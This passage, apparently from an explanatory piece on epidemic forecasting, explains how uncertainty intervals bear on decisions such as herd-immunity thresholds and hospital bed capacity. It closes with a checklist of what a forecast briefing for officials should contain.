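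Officials who hoped the epidemic would soon end on its own could still use that range to check whether enough people were immune. In a simple model, infections decline without any restrictions once a share of 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, where R is the reproduction number in normal life. If R is 2.8, as Knock and colleagues estimated for England, the share is 64%. The whole interval is below that, so Illinois could not yet rely on immunity. But if uneven mixing between people lowered the threshold to 50%, the interval would include it, and officials could not tell whether Illinois had reached it.

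An interval that is too narrow can make a decision look settled when it is still open. Suppose the government could add at most 120,000 hospital beds. The halved interval in the earlier example ends at 106,000, so a planner would conclude that the beds would almost certainly be enough. With the full spread, the chance of needing more than 120,000 is about 13%, so she should also look for ways to reduce the number of patients.

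Even a well-calibrated 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of an outcome above its upper end. If a shortage is more than 39 times as costly as a surplus, then under the cost rule the planner should prepare for more than the upper end. An interval that lies entirely on one side of a threshold therefore settles a decision only if a small chance of being wrong is tolerable.

### What to put in a briefing

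A briefing for an official who has to act on a forecast should contain:

- The decision and its threshold, such as whether to add beds to a hospital with room for 750 patients. Without a threshold, the official cannot tell whether a wide interval matters.
- The chance of crossing the threshold, and by how much and for how long. In the example of schools and masks, the chance alone favoured one policy and the total excess favoured the other.
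- The value to prepare for, with the costs behind it. The official should decide how much worse a shortage is than a surplus, and the modeller can then find the matching percentile. A briefing that gives several percentiles lets her change her mind about the costs without asking for a new forecast.
- How often the modeller's earlier intervals contained the outcome. A planner who does not know that the stated spread is half what it should be may leave 60,000 beds unprepared.
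- The assumptions that narrow the interval, with the result if each one fails. This follows Manski's advice to show how much of the precision comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.
- The options and scenarios that the analysts considered, who chose them, and whether adding or removing one changes the recommendation. The governor's choice changed when an adviser added an option she then rejected.
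- The actions that make sense across the whole interval, and the information that would help with the rest. In March 2020, a planner could have begun freeing beds at once and waited for more hospital data before paying for the most expensive ones.
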